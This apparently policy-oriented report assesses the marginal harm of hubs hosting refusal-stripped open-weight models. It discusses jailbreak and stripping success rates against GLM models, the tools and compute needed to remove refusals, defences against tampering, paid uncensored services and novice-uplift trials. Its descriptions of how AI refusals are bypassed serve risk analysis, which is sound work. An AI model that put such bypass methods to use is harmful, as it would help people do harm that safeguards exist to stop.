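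Open-weight models don't always refuse less than closed ones. The two safest models in the pilot were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. Because the original Falcon3 refuses so often, a stripped version would comply with many more harmful requests. But Falcon3 is much smaller and older than GLM-5.3, so the extra answers would probably be less useful to someone planning harm.

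### How well GLM's refusals hold

The GLM models are a useful test of the opposite case, in which a highly capable model's original release may already do much of what a stripped copy would. In July 2026, CAISI examined GLM-5.2 by running the original weights, downloaded from Hugging Face, on its own servers. The model refused most of 30 requests about offensive hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals), and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

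CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, which asks a model to build a working attack from a known flaw but does not mention a victim. The model never refused. CAISI concluded that its safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with hacking when the request is not framed as overtly malicious. On this kind of task, the original has no refusals for stripping to remove. If a hub deleted every stripped copy of GLM-5.2 but kept the original, people would be just as able to build exploits with it. Deleting the original too would take it away from everyone who uses it for ordinary programming.

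GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI treats all these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it used only prompts and did not test a stripped version.

Z.ai announced more safety precautions for GLM-5.3. It launched the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. The company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

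Only the last of these measures is part of the weights. Screening and monitoring are separate programs that run alongside a model, and anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can run it without them. Z.ai's service may therefore be much safer than the published model.

A month after GLM-5.3's weights appeared, Anthropic published its own tests of the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards". In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its refusals 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

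The range combines results from the original release and a stripped copy. According to Vonk, Anthropic tried three methods, 50 times each. Two left the weights unchanged and worked 64% and 92% of the time. The third used a copy that Anthropic had stripped and worked 100% of the time. With only 50 runs per method, the 64% could easily be off by ten points in either direction, and the four-run difference between 92% and 100% could be chance.

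When users made no attempt to get round the refusals, the original refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests and the stripped copy refused 2% to 12%. The 7.5% refusal rate that one uploader advertises for a stripped GLM-5.3 falls inside that range, but it comes from different tests. Z.ai's refusal training therefore worked on people who asked plainly, which makes "without meaningful safeguards" rather harsh, although the training did little to stop people who knew one simple trick.

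Anthropic competes with Z.ai and does not publish its own weights, as Vonk points out, so it has a commercial interest in showing that open models are unsafe. The comparison with Claude also slightly favors Anthropic, because two of the three methods need more control over the model than Anthropic gives its users, and only the third compared the models' refusals. But CAISI has no such interest, and its finding that GLM-5.2 would build exploits without refusing supports the same conclusion.

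This table brings the comparisons together. The last column is the stripped copy's compliance rate minus the original's, in percentage points.

| Test | Original release complies | Stripped copy complies | Added by stripping |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 20 modified models | 19.2% | 80.0% | 61 |
| GLM-5.3, asked plainly | Under 10% | 88–98% | At least 78 |
| GLM-5.3, less effective method on the original | 64% | 100% | 36 |
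| GLM-5.3, more effective method on the original | 92% | 100% | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, building exploits | 100% | Not tested | 0 |

The weaker the original model's refusals, the less a stripped copy adds. Both sides of the dispute tend to miss that, as a result, no single figure applies to all stripped models. Stripped GLM-5.3 adds almost 80 points for a person who types in a plain request and 8 for a person who knows the better method. For someone building exploits with GLM-5.2, stripping adds nothing.

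The people who gain least from a stripped copy are mostly skilled users, who would get past the refusals anyway. Evidence from expert testers will therefore understate how much a stripped copy helps beginners.

The better a developer trains a model to refuse, the more a stripped copy adds to what the original release already makes possible. A hub that hosts stripped copies therefore undoes more work by careful developers than by careless ones. If a model barely refuses, a hub could defend hosting a stripped version by arguing that the original is already a close substitute. That defence fails for a model with firm refusals, and it would become weaker generally if developers improved their refusal training.

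### What a compliance rate leaves out

Most of these tests count single requests, but real users try more than once, which is why Tech Against Terrorism described its own results as a lower bound. If an original release complies with 19.2% of unsafe requests and each attempt is independent, a user who tries five wordings of a question has about a 66% chance of getting at least one answer, which closes much of the gap with a stripped model. The true figure is lower, because a model that firmly refuses a question once will probably refuse it again.

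With long tasks the error runs the other way. An agent may meet many points at which it could refuse, and one refusal can end the job. If a task had 20 such points, a model that went ahead 90% of the time at each would finish about 12% of its attempts, while one that went ahead 98% of the time would finish about 67%. A gap of 8 points on single requests would have become a gap of 55. (Again, this assumes independence. GLM-5.2's behaviour on the exploit tasks, where it never refused, shows that a model may instead accept a whole type of work.)

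The rates also depend on what testers count as compliance. In the terrorism pilot, 15% of responses opened with a warning and then gave the content. A program that searched for apologetic phrases would classify these as refusals, while one that processed the full response would classify them as compliance. That choice alone can change a stripped model's advertised rate by several points, so the table's figures are better for comparing two versions of a model within one test than for ranking models across tests.

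A more serious limitation is that a compliant answer can be useless. CAISI states that its biology test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is accurate. A detailed recipe with the wrong temperature counts as full compliance, as does a correct one that anybody could have found in a library.

Compliance rates also treat the two kinds of model as alternatives, but a person can use both, as Williams and colleagues pointed out. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a case in which researchers showed that they could produce ransomware by having an uncensored model write basic malware and then getting a more capable model, with its safeguards intact, to refine it. The uncensored model was useful because it would do the one step that the more capable model refused. A test that scores each model separately would miss that.

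## How easily can users strip a model themselves?

Anyone who can't get a stripped model from a hub can try to make one. If stripping took everyone a few minutes, removing the hosted copies would hardly change p, the chance that a person obtains a refusal-free model. A few minutes is roughly right for a small model and a user who is comfortable typing commands, but not for a beginner or for the largest models.

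### Small models

According to WYSU, Heretic needs only two lines of instructions and can strip a model in a few minutes. Noam Schwartz of Alice said a laptop costing about $400 is enough.

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four free stripping tools on models with 7 billion to 15 billion parameters. The quickest took about 2 minutes per model, while Heretic, which tries many versions of the edit and keeps a good one, took 30 to 110 minutes. Young used a data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory, so a cheap laptop would take longer or manage only smaller models. One tool worked on all 16 models in the study, while another worked on only 5.

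An hour of waiting will not deter a programmer, but someone who has never installed software from a code repository may give up at the first error message, even if the instructions are short.

### Larger models

Stripping a model has not required much money since at least 2023, when Simon Lermen and two colleagues retrained a 70-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card for less than $200. The retrained model refused only about 1% of harmful requests. However, the three were AI researchers, and their budget didn't include the value of their expertise.

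Memory is a bigger obstacle. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, stripped eight models with 22 billion to 32 billion parameters, whose uncompressed weights took up 44 to 66 GB each. A good home graphics card has about 24 GB. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the same models would need only 11 to 16 GB, so a home computer may be able to run a compressed stripped copy but not strip the original as Young did. Its owner could rent a larger processor online, but that costs money and makes the job more complicated.

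Stripping the largest models requires a server. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) tried to strip 24 models, the largest of which was Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. They work for Cracken AI, a security company that wanted a model for authorised hacking. The project took about 600 processor-hours on eight data-centre processors with a combined 1.1 TB of memory. At an assumed $4 per processor-hour, the computing would have cost about $2,400, or $100 per model on average, although Kimi K2 must have cost far more than average.

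They wanted Kimi K2 to stop refusing requests about hacking but keep its other refusals. On their own test, its refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%. On prompts compiled from public benchmarks, its refusals of cybercrime requests fell only from 88% to 51%. Their early attempts had removed refusals on every subject, which they didn't want but which would suit someone who wanted no refusals at all.

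A model's size did not predict whether it would resist stripping. Mistral-Large and GLM 4.7 hardly changed, while some much smaller models lost refusals of every kind. But Anthropic and at least one Hugging Face uploader have since stripped GLM-5.3, so GLM 4.7's resistance to one method did not mean that later models in the family couldn't be stripped.

Some models are too big even for a server like Cracken AI's. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports that its software could not strip Llama-3.1-405B on eight data-centre processors, because the software could neither spread the work over several servers nor handle compressed models. The weights of Kimi K3, released in July 2026, take up 1.4 TB according to the news site Forkast, more than the total memory of the server Hadetskyi and colleagues used.

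### What a ready-made copy saves

The table sets these reported costs beside the main thing that a hosted copy would save.

| Parameters | Hardware used | Reported time or cost | What a hosted copy mainly saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–15 billion | One data-centre processor | 2–110 minutes per model | The need for technical skill |
| 22–32 billion | One processor with more memory than a home card | Up to 100 trial edits per method | A larger processor, if the copy is compressed |
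| 70 billion | One graphics card | Under $200 | Expertise and a modest sum |
| Up to 1 trillion | Eight data-centre processors | About 600 processor-hours for 24 models | Little, for someone who already has the server |

Hosting a stripped version of a small model mainly helps people who could not strip it themselves, since it saves everyone else very little work. Small models are also the ones that most of these people can run.

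For a very large model, by contrast, a ready-made stripped copy adds little. Anyone who can run Kimi K3 at full size already has an expensive server and probably the staff to maintain it, and could strip the model in some extra hours on the same hardware.

There are two exceptions. Someone may compress a stripped model until it runs on a cheaper machine, whose owner could not have edited the full version. A hub matters a good deal in this case, because people find the compressed copy there. Someone may also run a stripped model on a server and sell access, so that customers need only a web browser. The hub matters much less then, because a company that can serve a trillion-parameter model could strip the original itself.

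### Whether a home-made copy works as well

Attempts to strip a model vary widely in how well they work. Young's 2026 study used several methods to produce 42 stripped models from ten originals, then gave each one 972 harmful prompts. The stripped models still refused between 0.6% and 90.1% of the prompts, according to an automatic judge, and the one that refused most did so about as often as its original. When Young repeated the procedure on two small models with different random starting points, the refusal rate typically changed by about 9 percentage points, and in one case by 25. A beginner who runs a tool once may therefore end up with a model that still refuses harmful requests.

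Young also tested eight hosted stripped models that other people had published, made from five of the same originals. They refused 6.4% of the prompts on average, compared with 31.5% for the 42 that Young made. The two groups contain different mixes of models, so the gap is only a rough guide. Four of the eight refused less often than Young's best version of the same original. For Qwen3.8-27B, one hosted copy refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's best version.

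This probably understates what a persistent person could achieve alone. Young allowed each edit to change the model only slightly and stopped after 100 attempts. Uploaders can keep going, and they presumably publish their successes more often than their failures. But the need for trial and error also makes a hosted copy useful, because someone else has already done it. Much of the supply comes from experienced producers. 10a Labs cites Sokhansanj's finding that the top 5% of producers made 60% of the uncensored models in that study.

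Stripping can also make a model less able. The measured losses depend heavily on what the researchers tested:

- Hadetskyi and colleagues gave their 24 models a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The largest loss was 2.8 percentage points, and no other model's score moved by more than 0.6.
- Young's 2026 study used five tests, covering knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and writing code. The average change for the 42 models ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9.
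- In Young's 2025 comparison, scores on school mathematics problems changed by anything from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the tool and the model. The worst case took a score of about 71 down to about 52.
- *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four models that write out their working, using competition mathematics, graduate-level science and hard reasoning puzzles. Their scores generally fell after the researchers removed the refusal direction.

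The knowledge test seems the least informative of these, because a model can pick the right multiple-choice answer even if its reasoning has become slightly less reliable, whereas one slip in a long calculation can make the answer wrong. None of these studies measured long agent tasks, where small errors could do more damage. Anthropic's finding that stripped GLM-5.3 was no worse at science questions therefore doesn't settle whether stripping makes models less capable.

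In the worst single result, from a side experiment in Young's 2026 study, a modified editing method removed more refusals from one of Google's Gemma models but lowered its score on a coding test by 53 points. The drop did not show up in the usual measure of damage during editing. Someone stripping a model at home could easily miss such a drop if they checked only whether the model had stopped refusing.

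Downloading a copy doesn't guarantee quality either. Young published 41 of the edited models on Hugging Face, including the one that refuses as often as its original and the one that lost 53 points. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) found subtler faults in two copies by a single prolific uploader. The copies and their originals made 21,600 predictions about whether Warsaw shares would rise or fall. No model refused the task or showed any skill at it, but one stripped copy predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than its original, and the other 7.4 points more often. Both copies also used fewer words expressing uncertainty in their explanations. So stripping had changed the models' decisions on a task unrelated to refusal.

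One of Fafuła's copies also came with an outdated template, the file that puts a user's text into the format a model needs. The template garbled the instructions, so Fafuła had to discard that copy's first results and rerun it. Most home users would have missed the problem or blamed the model.

A hub gives people some help avoiding bad copies. Hugging Face's model pages show how many users have liked a model and have a discussion tab where users can report faults, which a model made at home lacks. The refusal rates that uploaders advertise are a weaker guide. In Young's 2026 study, refusal counts based on stock phrases differed from the automatic judge's by an average of 7 points per model.

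### Willingness without knowledge

Even successful stripping only makes a model willing to answer. Of the responses from Young's larger stripped models that the judge did not count as refusals, a second program classed about a quarter as not harmful. Young also cites an experiment in which removing refusals raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

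A developer can use this limit by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at hacking as training went on. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

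Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills. Each had three attempts at writing a working attack on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

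The cuts therefore doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. This is probably because writing an attack requires the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7%, so an attacker hindered by the cuts could use that model instead.

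The weights of K3.1 Pro have been on Hugging Face since early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Stripping the model would not restore the missing 9.5 points, because refusals are not the cause of the gap. Someone would have to teach the model the missing material, which would be much harder than stripping it, and few people would bother for a 9.5-point gain.

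Filtering seems to work better in biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained without text on biological topics that could help someone make a weapon. They did poorly on tests related to biological threats but were generally as capable as unfiltered models. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by retraining them on up to 300 million tokens, roughly as much text as 2,000 novels. Facts about dangerous pathogens are probably easier to separate from the rest of biology than hacking is from programming. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user finds elsewhere and pastes into the prompt.

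Where filtering works, it reduces h, the amount a refusal-free model adds to a person's ability to do harm. This limits the harm from both hosted and home-made copies, and an uploader can't undo the filtering in an afternoon.

### Making refusals harder to remove

Developers can also train a model so that its refusals survive tampering. Young's 2026 study reviews several attempts, most of them on models with about 8 billion parameters. One defence cut an attack's success rate from 53% to 10%, and another cut the success rate of an attack using Heretic from 88.7% to 18%. With a third, stripping removes the refusals, but the model then answers most dangerous questions with false information. An uploader who tested only for refusals would miss this and advertise the model as fully stripped.

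Such defences look best against the attack they were designed to stop. Young cites a later test of defences against retraining. An attacker who instead edited the weights and kept the best of many attempts succeeded 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 99% against an undefended model.

Ordinary releases are not steadily becoming harder to strip, either. Young compared older and newer models from the same developers. With established methods, the newer models kept between 1 point fewer and 37 points more of their refusals than the older ones. With a recent method, they kept between 26 points fewer and 34 points more. Under the recent method, Qwen's newer model kept more of its refusals than its predecessor did, while Gemma's newer model lost almost all of its refusals.

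If developers found a defence that stopped most people from stripping models themselves, hosted copies would matter more, because most people could then get a stripped model only from an expert who had got past the defence.

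## What do convenience and discoverability change?

Stripped models were plentiful before automated tools made them easy to produce. In a study published in September 2026, 10a Labs found signs that making these models slightly easier to install led programmers to build many more applications on them. The growth began around the time that installing one became simple, months before production surged. If easier installation did cause this growth, a hub can add to harm just by saving people effort, even when they could get the same model in other ways.

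### How 10a Labs counted models and applications

The researchers searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, some of them in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published, which gave them 17,727 candidate repositories. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted these and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. The other 12,360 were 3,471 models that the uploader had stripped or otherwise altered to comply, 8,164 repackaged copies of such models, 547 blends of stripped models with others, and 178 datasets for training refusals away.

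About two-thirds of the repositories, then, are copies of someone else's work. Mostly different accounts do the stripping and the repackaging. At least 1,055 accounts published stripped models and at least 1,011 published repackaged copies, but only 24% of the first group also published copies. Most accounts that stripped models (61%) published just one. Repackaging is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the copies. The largest made 36% of them, using a partly automated process, and takes requests from the public. Another has converted more than 26,000 models, most of them ordinary ones, so some stripped copies are a by-product of volunteers converting models in general.

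Stripped models have an average of 2.4 copies each, but the number varies widely. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, or more than nine per model, while the remaining models averaged about 1.9. A popular stripped model is therefore likely to exist in several formats that suit home computers, but an obscure one may exist only in a form that beginners can't use.

10a Labs then searched GitHub for software that uses these models. Among 44,705 candidates, it identified 1,643 applications that include a stripped model, recommend one or use one by default. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing programs another 16%. The rest included role-play, story-writing and coding tools. 110 of the applications connected to the messaging service Telegram, where people can chat with a stripped model without installing anything.

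The researchers classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Their definition of malicious covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could describe an erotic story generator. The collection contains 257 cybersecurity tools and 9 malware generators. Even if all of those were classed as malicious, at least 145 of the 411 would be other kinds of application.

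### Did easier installation increase use?

Programmers published about 30 new applications a month that used stripped models in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025. The output of newly stripped models jumped later, from about 89 a month to about 338, after the first models made with the stripping tool Heretic appeared on Hugging Face in November 2025. That jump can't have caused the rise in applications, which began months earlier.

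10a Labs credits Ollama, the program for running models at home, whose catalogue was maturing in mid-2025. Ollama lets a programmer add a model to an application with a single command, without converting files or comparing formats. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, and those for 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of stripped models, which Ollama's catalogue offers by default, powers 30% of the applications. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family's place in the catalogue, and secondarily to how many models its creator has published.

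These users can write software, so most of them could probably have used a less convenient model. If ease of installation matters to them, it presumably matters more to people who can't program.

But convenience might affect which stripped model people use without affecting whether they use one at all. The success of the default family is good evidence that convenience affects which one they choose. It provides little evidence about marginal harm, because a programmer who took the default model might otherwise have taken another stripped one. The growth in applications is more relevant to whether people use a stripped model at all, but the evidence on that question is weaker.

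Open-weight models also improved in 2025, which made more applications worth building, and AI coding assistants made it quicker to write any small program. 10a Labs had no comparison group to separate the effects of these changes from Ollama's. Applications that use ordinary open-weight models would be an obvious one. If their number also grew about fivefold, the growth in applications that use stripped models was probably just part of the general trend. Researchers could also study a more exact event than a catalogue "maturing". They could find the date on which a particular stripped model entered Ollama's catalogue, then check whether applications that use it became more common afterwards.

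The figures on Ollama and Hugging Face are also hard to interpret. Ollama is a general program for running models, and it can load files from Hugging Face, so an application that mentions Ollama may still depend on Hugging Face.

Nor does the timing rule out a large effect from greater supply. 10a Labs stopped collecting data in early March 2026, about four months after Heretic's first models appeared, which may have been too soon for the extra models to lead to extra applications. Interest in stripped models also seems to have grown independently of Heretic. The tool accounted for 54% of newly stripped models in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period after its release, people were making about 155 models a month by other means, compared with 89 before. (Some of the 155 may be Heretic models whose uploaders didn't mention the tool.)

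Classification errors are another problem, because GPT-5 sorted the repositories in one pass and 10a Labs did not check its decisions against human judgements. This casts more doubt on the 25% figure than on the trend, since a constant error rate would distort every month alike.

The applications may also have few users. Together they had about 11,600 GitHub stars (the site's equivalent of likes), an average of about seven each. Many are probably personal projects that only their developers ever ran.

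The security firms SentinelLABS and Censys scanned the internet and found 175,108 publicly reachable computers running Ollama, according to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*. At least 201 of them, about 0.1%, used a standard "uncensored" prompt that told the model to disregard its safeguards. The researchers could see only some of the prompts, and the count leaves out stripped models that need no such prompt. People who leave a computer open to strangers may also differ from typical Ollama users. Still, the machines overwhelmingly ran the same handful of model families, and 48% had models in one compressed format. That fits the idea that people take whatever is easiest to run, but again it mostly concerns which model they choose.

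Easier installation probably increased the use of stripped models, because it removed an obstacle and the rise in applications came at about the same time. How much of the fivefold rise it explains is unknown.

### Where criminal services get their models

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for services and forum posts that rely on uncensored models. The researchers first had to identify the models, many of which have incomplete descriptions. Because a model's page often names its parent and the data used to retrain it, they built a network of 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets linked by these relationships. They labelled some of these from their descriptions and trained a neural network to infer the rest. For example, a model retrained on a collection of harmful answers is probably uncensored, whatever is written on its page.

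The method identified 11,598 uncensored models as of July 2025. The researchers put harmful questions to a sample of 84 and judged all of them uncensored. On models they had already labelled, the network gave the correct label almost 99% of the time. Searching descriptions for telltale words gave the correct label 74% of the time, and asking a Llama model to judge each description did so 85% of the time. The Llama result gives a rough idea of how often a single pass by a language model can be wrong, although 10a Labs used a stronger model.

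The study's definition is wider than "safety-stripped" and includes any model without adequate safeguards, even if nobody removed them. At least seven of its ten most downloaded models are base models or original releases, and those seven account for about 40% of the downloads of all 11,598 models. The study's most striking figure, over 19 million downloads of an uncensored model, is for Mistral-7B, an ordinary base model.

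Lin and colleagues started with 853 web applications that advertised uncensored AI. They identified the models behind 65 of them by reading settings pages and user discussions and by watching network traffic. Of these, 52 used models from the uncensored list, all of which were publicly hosted. The most common offering was sexual role-play, with 37 services, followed by uncensored chat with 15. Ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and eight offered sexual story-writing, with some services counted in more than one category. The researchers call 43 of the services malicious, mostly because of sexual content. Much of that content may be legal material for adults, but 29 of the 37 role-play services included characters that users could steer into role-play involving child sexual abuse.

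The operators seem to have used the hub's descriptions to choose models, since the model's stated purpose matched the service in 85% of cases. One role-play service, which had more than 14,000 active users and charged up to $99.99 a month, ran on two repackaged copies from Hugging Face that it had renamed. A business like that could have afforded to strip a small model itself, so it could have operated without the hub, though with more trouble. Without the hub, a hobbyist testing an idea for a service might have given up. The study can't show how many of the 52 began as hobbyists' tests.

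Evidence from criminal forums is thinner. The researchers found 32 relevant listings on three forums. Twenty promoted finished applications. One of these was WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals in 2023, whose seller claimed it ran on GPT-J. Since GPT-J is a base model, the seller would have had no refusals to strip, which supports the argument that base models were adequate substitutes at the time. In the other 12 listings, experienced users told newcomers how to build their own versions and named uncensored models to use. Because these posts named the models, readers didn't need Hugging Face's search to find them, but they did need somewhere to download them in a form that would run on their computers.

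Lin and colleagues searched the forums by model name, so they would have missed any post that didn't name one. But 32 listings are too few to support a claim that stripped models are central to cybercrime.

They also examined 229 GitHub applications and judged 14 (6%) malicious, compared with 10a Labs' 25%. All 14 were for role-play or story-writing. Two security professionals read each repository and had to agree on the verdict. The studies used different searches and covered different periods, so 10a Labs isn't necessarily wrong, but the gap suggests that the malicious share depends heavily on what reviewers count as malicious.

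### What download counts can show

The number of downloads is not the number of people downloading, but some writers treat the two as the same. Iftach Orr, a co-founder of the AI security company Alice, claims in the headline of *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (2026) that "millions" download dangerous models, but in the article Orr says that the models have millions of downloads.

Hugging Face counts a request for information about a file as a download, even if the user never fetches the file. Repackaged copies are especially prone to overcounting because one repository often holds the same model compressed to several sizes, and each size is a separate file with its own count. If 100 people download all the files in a repository with ten sizes, the counter rises by 1,000. The company says that most people take only one file, so the usual error is smaller. Users in a forum thread, *downloadsAllTime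 decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, also noticed that some running totals had gone down.

Much of the download traffic comes from software. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that old models had implausibly many downloads because automatic programs kept fetching them. One widely used program downloaded the same small model every time its developers ran their tests. The researchers, some of whom work for Hugging Face, had access to internal records, so they could count each user at most once a day per model. In many analyses they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old. Lin and colleagues' totals have neither correction, and most of the base models at the top of their list are old.

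Average downloads are also misleading. The models Lin and colleagues studied averaged 15,461 downloads each, but fewer than 8% had more than 10,000. Longpre and colleagues found that more than half of all models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 downloads in total. A count of 6,000 or 12,000 stripped repositories is therefore a poor measure of use, because most of them may have hardly any users.

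Download counts can also be far lower than the number of people who use a model. They leave out copies that people get from Ollama or another hub. The role-play service described by Lin and colleagues could have served all of its 14,000 users after downloading each of its two models once.

The counts are more useful for comparing similar models of the same age and format. Longpre and colleagues' corrected figures show how much people value convenience. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the largest share of downloads (16.4%) went to a group that repackages other developers' models for LM Studio, a desktop chat program. DeepSeek, which makes its own models, came second with 9.6%. Most of those downloads did not involve stripped models, but people who want a stripped model have no obvious reason to value convenience less.

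Hugging Face could produce much better figures. According to its *Publisher Analytics*, some paying organisations can get request logs for their own models, with a scrambled identifier for each user or internet address and the country the request came from. The company could use similar records to estimate how many different people download stripped models and how many of them arrive by searching for "uncensored", though the records wouldn't show what anyone did with a model afterwards.

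### The steps a hub saves

A person who wants answers that ordinary chatbots refuse has to learn that stripped models exist, choose one, get it in a suitable format and run it. Hugging Face helps with each step, but so do Ollama and the companies that sell access to stripped models online.

| Step | Hugging Face | Ollama | Paid online service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that stripped models exist | Labels them and links many to their originals | Lists some in its catalogue | Advertises them |
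| Choosing one | Shows likes, downloads and comments | Offers a much smaller choice | Makes the choice, or offers a short menu |
| Converting it | Hosts copies that volunteers have converted | Supplies models ready to run | Customer has nothing to convert |
| Running it | Opens many copies in a desktop program | Runs them on the user's computer | Runs them on its own servers |

If Hugging Face stopped offering stripped models but Ollama still did, someone who already used Ollama would hardly notice. Converting and running models would be as easy as before, and a smaller choice of models might even help a beginner. People who wanted an unusual model, such as one for a particular language, would lose more. Ollama's catalogue would also become less up to date if its uploaders depend on Hugging Face for new models, as the repackagers do.

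Other hubs are a less complete substitute. Lin and colleagues searched five of them for the 11,598 models in their study and found 3,826, or 33%, on at least one. Nearly all of those were on two Chinese platforms, OpenCSG and ModelScope. Users who found the right site might still struggle with its unfamiliar interface.

Discovery is the hardest step to assess. Someone browsing Hugging Face for a famous model can come across a stripped version by accident, which is much less likely on a site they have never heard of. But people also learn that these models exist from news reports, social media and forum posts, and can then search for them. Without knowing how people first hear of stripped models, we can't say how many would never find out about them if Hugging Face stopped listing them.

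A person who gives up at any step never gets a model, so making one step easier can have a large effect if most people were giving up there. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of every 100 interested people find a suitable model, but only five of them can convert it. If a volunteer's repackaged copy raised that five to 40, eight times as many people would succeed, although the number of stripped models would have barely changed. Once Ollama offers the same model ready to run, the hub's repackaged copy makes a difference only to people who don't use Ollama.

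### Paid services

A paid service handles nearly every step and supplies a computer powerful enough to run the largest models. Abliteration AI, a startup in Palo Alto, began selling access to a stripped GLM-5.3 in September 2026. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, the company targets developers who find the refusals of mainstream models excessive, and promotes the model for offensive security work. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that the company did the stripping itself and doesn't offer the altered weights for download. It needed only Z.ai's original release, so removing every stripped copy from Hugging Face would not affect its business.

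Venice.ai is more closely tied to the hub. 10a Labs found that volunteers had published 73 repackaged copies of the stripped model Venice.ai commissioned, and that 77 GitHub repositories used either that model or the company's online service. At least one of those repositories was a clone of WormGPT. Venice.ai also sells access to a smaller GLM model stripped with Heretic, alongside mainstream models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a customer who already pays for an ordinary model there can switch to a stripped one without changing services.

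Paid services can impose limits that can't be enforced on a downloaded model. Abliteration AI told Gizmodo that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that the company is working on preventing violence and lets business customers add their own restrictions, but has not yet introduced robust identity checks. The company's co-founder argues that defenders need to imitate attackers to keep up with them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations finds it alarming that American companies can sell such access without regulation. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* proposes obligations that would extend to companies running models for customers. These would be easier to enforce than rules about private copies, because a service has an operator, a payment system and servers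 that can be switched off.

For some users, though, a service is a poor replacement for a download because it costs money, may close their account, and may let its operator see what they ask. These drawbacks would matter to a careful person planning a serious crime, but NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence despite the trail this can leave. Such people might be just as willing to use a paid service.

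## How much does a refusal-free model help a novice do harm?

Making stripped models easier to get adds to harm only if people can do more damage with them than with whatever they would have used otherwise. Most of the trials that seem to measure this difference compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. That comparison is too broad for the dispute about hubs, because it includes help that an ordinary chatbot would have given the same person.

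Hosting a refusal-free model can add much less harm than a comparison between that model and a search engine suggests. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people attempt the same crime. With a search engine, 10 would succeed. With an ordinary chatbot, which refuses some of their requests, 14 would succeed, and with a refusal-free model, 16. The ordinary chatbot therefore adds 4 crimes, and the absence of refusals adds 2 more. If 70% of the people would otherwise have stripped a model themselves or found one elsewhere, hosting adds only 0.6 of those 2 crimes. The refusal-free model raises the success rate by 60% compared with a search engine, but hosting it raises the rate by only about 4% compared with not hosting it.

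The estimate of 2 extra crimes assumes that people keep using the chatbot after it refuses. If every chatbot refuses and a person has only the search engine left, a refusal-free model raises that person's chance from 10 in 1,000 to 16 in 1,000. So h in the marginal harm formula depends on both how easily a person gives up and how firmly the alternatives refuse.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices had access to a biology laboratory near Boston for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the relevant techniques. They worked alone on five tasks, which used a harmless virus and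 stood in for the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training and unlimited attempts, but nobody told them which materials to use or how the equipment worked.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

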